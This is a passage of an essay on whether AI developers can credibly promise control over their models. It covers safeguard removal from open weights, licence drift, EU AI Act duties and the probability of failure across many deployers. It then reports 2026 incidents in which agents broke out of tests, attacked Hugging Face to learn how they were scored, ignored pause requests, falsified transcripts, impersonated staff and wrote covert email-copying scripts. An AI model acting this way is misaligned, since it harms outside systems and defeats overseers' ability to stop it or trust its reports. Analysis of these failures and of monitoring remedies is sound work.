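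Users can also remove the safeguards that a developer has trained into a model. In 2023 Pranav Gade and colleagues reported doing this to a version of Llama 2 for less than $200. Other safeguards, such as software that screens a hosted model's answers, are separate from the weights and run only if the user installs them.

Releasing a model's weights makes a different promise more credible, namely that the model will stay available. A university that builds its research on a hosted model has to trust the developer not to change the model, raise the price or close the account. If it downloads the weights, it no longer has to. The release binds the developer much as the bet bound Schelling's house buyer, because the developer can't take the weights back. For the same reason, the developer can promise very little about how people will use the model.

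### How licence terms disappear

A licence can still ask users to respect certain limits and pass them on. In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) measured how often users pass them on. They collected licence information for 364,917 datasets and about 1.6 million models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. They then searched GitHub, where programmers publish code, for Python programs that used any of 9,112 popular models. After excluding programs that only mentioned a model in a comment, they had 136,375 software projects, which used 6,999 of the models.

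Jewitt and colleagues then compared each model's licence with the licence of the project using it. A model's licence might ban its use for harassment and require anyone who builds on it to repeat the ban. If a project then gave its own users a licence with almost no conditions, they counted a violation. They found violations in 35.5% of the 362,424 links between a model and a project that they could classify. Licences written specially for machine learning often restrict use, but only 0.4% of projects using models with such licences had a licence of the same kind. The figure was 25.3% for copyleft licences, an older type that requires derived work to carry the same terms.

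The 35.5% figure depends heavily on the rules for deciding which licences conflict. Under two other sets of rules, the rate was 1.1% or 3.2%. Jewitt and colleagues argue that traditional rules overlook machine-learning licences, and this explains most of the gap. In 85% of the violations they counted, a permissive licence replaced a machine-learning one, and without those cases the rate would be about 5%. But many of the projects probably contain only code that fetches the model from Hugging Face, where the original licence is still displayed. Lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether such a project must repeat the terms.

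A missing clause is also not misuse, since someone who never saw a ban on harassment may not want to harass anyone. Carelessness seems to explain much of the drift, since in 86.4% of the violations the project could have removed the conflict by choosing a different licence.

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) also found that licences tended to shift from restrictive to permissive as people adapted models on Hugging Face, even where this might break the original terms. It suggests that pressure towards openness outweighs fear of enforcement. A developer therefore can't count on its licence conditions reaching the end user.

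### Who answers under EU law

The European Union's AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose model, normally the company that developed it. Providers of the most advanced models must assess and reduce systemic risks, including loss of control over the model, according to the European Commission's *Learn more about guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. If another company builds the model into a product, the developer remains responsible for the model, and the other company must ensure the product complies.

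Under guidelines that the Commission published in July 2025, a company that modifies a model becomes a provider too, but only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The main indicator is whether the modifier used more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* explains that if the modifier cannot find out or estimate that amount, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ arithmetic operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other. A modifier that becomes a provider has duties only for the modification.

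The Commission expects few current modifications to reach the threshold, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). This spares a small firm that adapts a model to answer tax questions. But computing power is a poor measure of how dangerous a modification is. If a developer trained a model with 6 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold would be 2 × 10²⁵. Someone who removed the model's safeguards with 10²⁰ operations would use only one 200,000th of that.

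The European Commission could still call such a change significant, because the threshold is only indicative. However, the Commission's *General FAQ* says modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances". Somebody could therefore remove the safeguards from an open-weight model and publish the result without taking on a provider's duties, and the original developer could not withdraw it.

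Developers can also shed duties, much as a state is responsible for less when it backs a militia without directing its operations. If a developer explicitly excludes use in the EU, a downstream company that brings the model there becomes the provider, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*.

### Promising effort or promising an outcome

French contract law separates obligations of means from obligations of result. A doctor normally promises to treat a patient competently, whereas a carrier promises that the parcel will arrive. A developer that promises to monitor its customers and cut off abusers within a day is promising effort, and it can keep that promise by its own actions. If it promises that nobody will misuse its model, it is promising an outcome, and any customer can break the promise. (The White House accord is mostly about effort.)

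Suppose 100 companies deploy a model and each independently complies with the developer's rules with probability 0.99. The chance that all of them comply is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. For that chance to reach 0.9, each company would have to comply with probability about 0.999. With 1,000 companies at 0.99, the chance that all comply is about one in 23,000. An outcome promise therefore becomes harder to keep as the developer gains customers, even if the new customers are as reliable as the old ones.

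Deployers of the same model are unlikely to fail independently, because they share its flaws and often use the same host and software. The table shows the effect of this correlation, where r is again the chance that all the deployers behave alike.

| Correlation r | All 100 comply | Ten or more fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.37 | less than 0.000001 |
| 0.1 | 0.43 | 0.001 |
| 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.005 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

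The average number of failures is one in every row, but correlation makes failures more likely to happen together. This raises the chance of a clean record and also of a disaster in which everyone fails at once. Sharing a contractor can correlate developers' failures. Collins (2026), in *Google’s Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI testing*, reports that Google's agents broke out of a test environment during work with Irregular, an outside testing firm. A flaw in such a firm's environment could affect every developer that uses it.

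Promises of effort are easier to believe than promises of results, but they guarantee less. The chemical companies' auditors could certify good procedures without showing that emissions fell, and a developer could review every complaint on time and still miss most misuse. One remedy is to promise a response to the bad outcome, as medieval towns did by paying for their merchants' defaults. A developer could promise to compensate victims of misuse. It would need only its own money to keep that promise, and it would have a reason to choose its customers carefully.

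### The agent incidents of 2026

In 2026 several developers learned that their agents had accessed other people's computer systems without authorisation. This happened even though a developer trains its agents and can switch off those it runs, which should give it more control over them than over its customers.

The largest known case began with a test of how well OpenAI's models could exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without internet access. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them exchanged messages anyway, and that about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face in July. The attackers seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that agents took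 control of a cluster of OpenAI's research computers. The attack on Hugging Face did not improve the agents' scores, because most already had answers that the scoring software would have accepted.

OpenAI was slow to understand what was happening. In late May, one of its teams had seen an agent using a message board, and some forbidden internet access. The leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not know how much the agents were communicating. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, four days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents.

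The agents were a loosely cohesive group. METR describes one agent that organised much of the work and sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. But agents ignored requests to pause, and some refused to take part because they considered the attack unethical. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code but did so after another told it to. The refusals did not protect Hugging Face, because the willing agents did not need the others' consent.

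Anthropic disclosed four incidents between July and September. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’: Stuart Russell’s warning about AI agents rings true* describes them:

- One model read a user's personal information on an outside system.
- Another deleted records at a real business whose name resembled that of its fictional target.
- A third broke into unrelated accounts before backing off.
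- A fourth published malicious software, which real systems then installed.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the first three incidents it reported happened at an outside tester, where somebody had left internet access open by mistake. The instructions told the models they had no such access, which may have led them to treat real systems as part of the exercise.

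In an October case, Trajectory Labs, a downstream company, gave agents an impossible task and repeatedly told them not to give up. TecnoAndroid's *Gemini* reports that about 40 of them probed the website of Epoch AI, a research organisation, and that some posed as its employees. When the two organisations moved the test to a copy of the site, some agents found their way back to the real one. According to Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website*, the agents reached no private data. Trajectory Labs identified the model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, running with its built-in safeguards on, though Epoch did not verify this. If the identification is correct, Google's ability to keep any promise about how its agents behave depended on the instructions its customer gave them.

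Outsiders may not know when an agent has broken such a promise. *AI agents made failed hacking attempts on Canada's national archive* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the research group Transluce attributed hacking attempts on the archive in May and June to AI agents. By October, Canada had found no breach and OpenAI was still reviewing the matter. People can also blame agents wrongly. After computer failures at several large American organisations in November, the homeland security secretary said a contact of his suspected superintelligence. Investigations instead pointed to ordinary causes, such as a router installation and a software bug, according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*.

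### Can better safeguards restore control?

The developers reply that they ran these tests without the protections they give their products. OpenAI had left out many of its usual safeguards to see what its models could do. It later found that the instructions and surrounding software it uses in ChatGPT could make its model over 100 times less likely to break into infrastructure during the same kind of test. It also says its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

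OpenAI now requires this monitoring whenever it trains or tests a model with tools, if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in July. After an alert of the most serious kind, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This promise of effort sets a definite standard, and an embedded evaluator could check whether OpenAI meets it.

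Anthropic admits it had largely relied on one layer of defence. It has added software that blocks an agent's attempt to escape, ends the task and alerts a person. It has also asked every outside organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow the same practices. These include isolating the test, confirming that the task is solvable and monitoring the agents as they work.

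Developers may also be able to reduce the problem through training. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed exercises that rewarded cheating. In simulations, this model tried to break out and attack other systems, while Anthropic's ordinary models did not misbehave to the same degree. The models may behave differently outside simulations.

The case is fairly persuasive because some failures were plainly avoidable, but most of the evidence comes from the developers. OpenAI tuned the monitors in its investigation to behaviour it already knew about, so they may work less well on new behaviour. METR's investigation did not cover OpenAI's planned fixes. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. The changes were small, but monitors would become less reliable if agents got better at falsifying transcripts.

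A fix can also cause a new problem. On 18 November OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but never ran them. OpenAI thinks this may have come from training meant to make its models resist malicious instructions.

A developer that makes break-ins a hundred times rarer may still be unable to promise that no agent will ever break into an outside system. Suppose one run in 1,000 leads to a break-in without safeguards, and one in 100,000 with them. Over 10,000 independent runs, the safeguards cut the chance of at least one break-in from near certainty to about 10%. Over a million runs, at least one break-in is nearly certain even with the safeguards. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July tests alone.

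How much this matters depends on how much damage one failure can do. Amodei warned in September that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Others may find this forecast extreme, but if he is even roughly right, a 10% chance of failure is far too high, and even a response within the promised 30 minutes may come too late.

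These safeguards also work only if someone runs them. OpenAI expects open-weight models to match the capabilities of its July agents soon. Whoever downloads such a model will decide whether to monitor it, and the model's developer may learn of an attack only from the victim.
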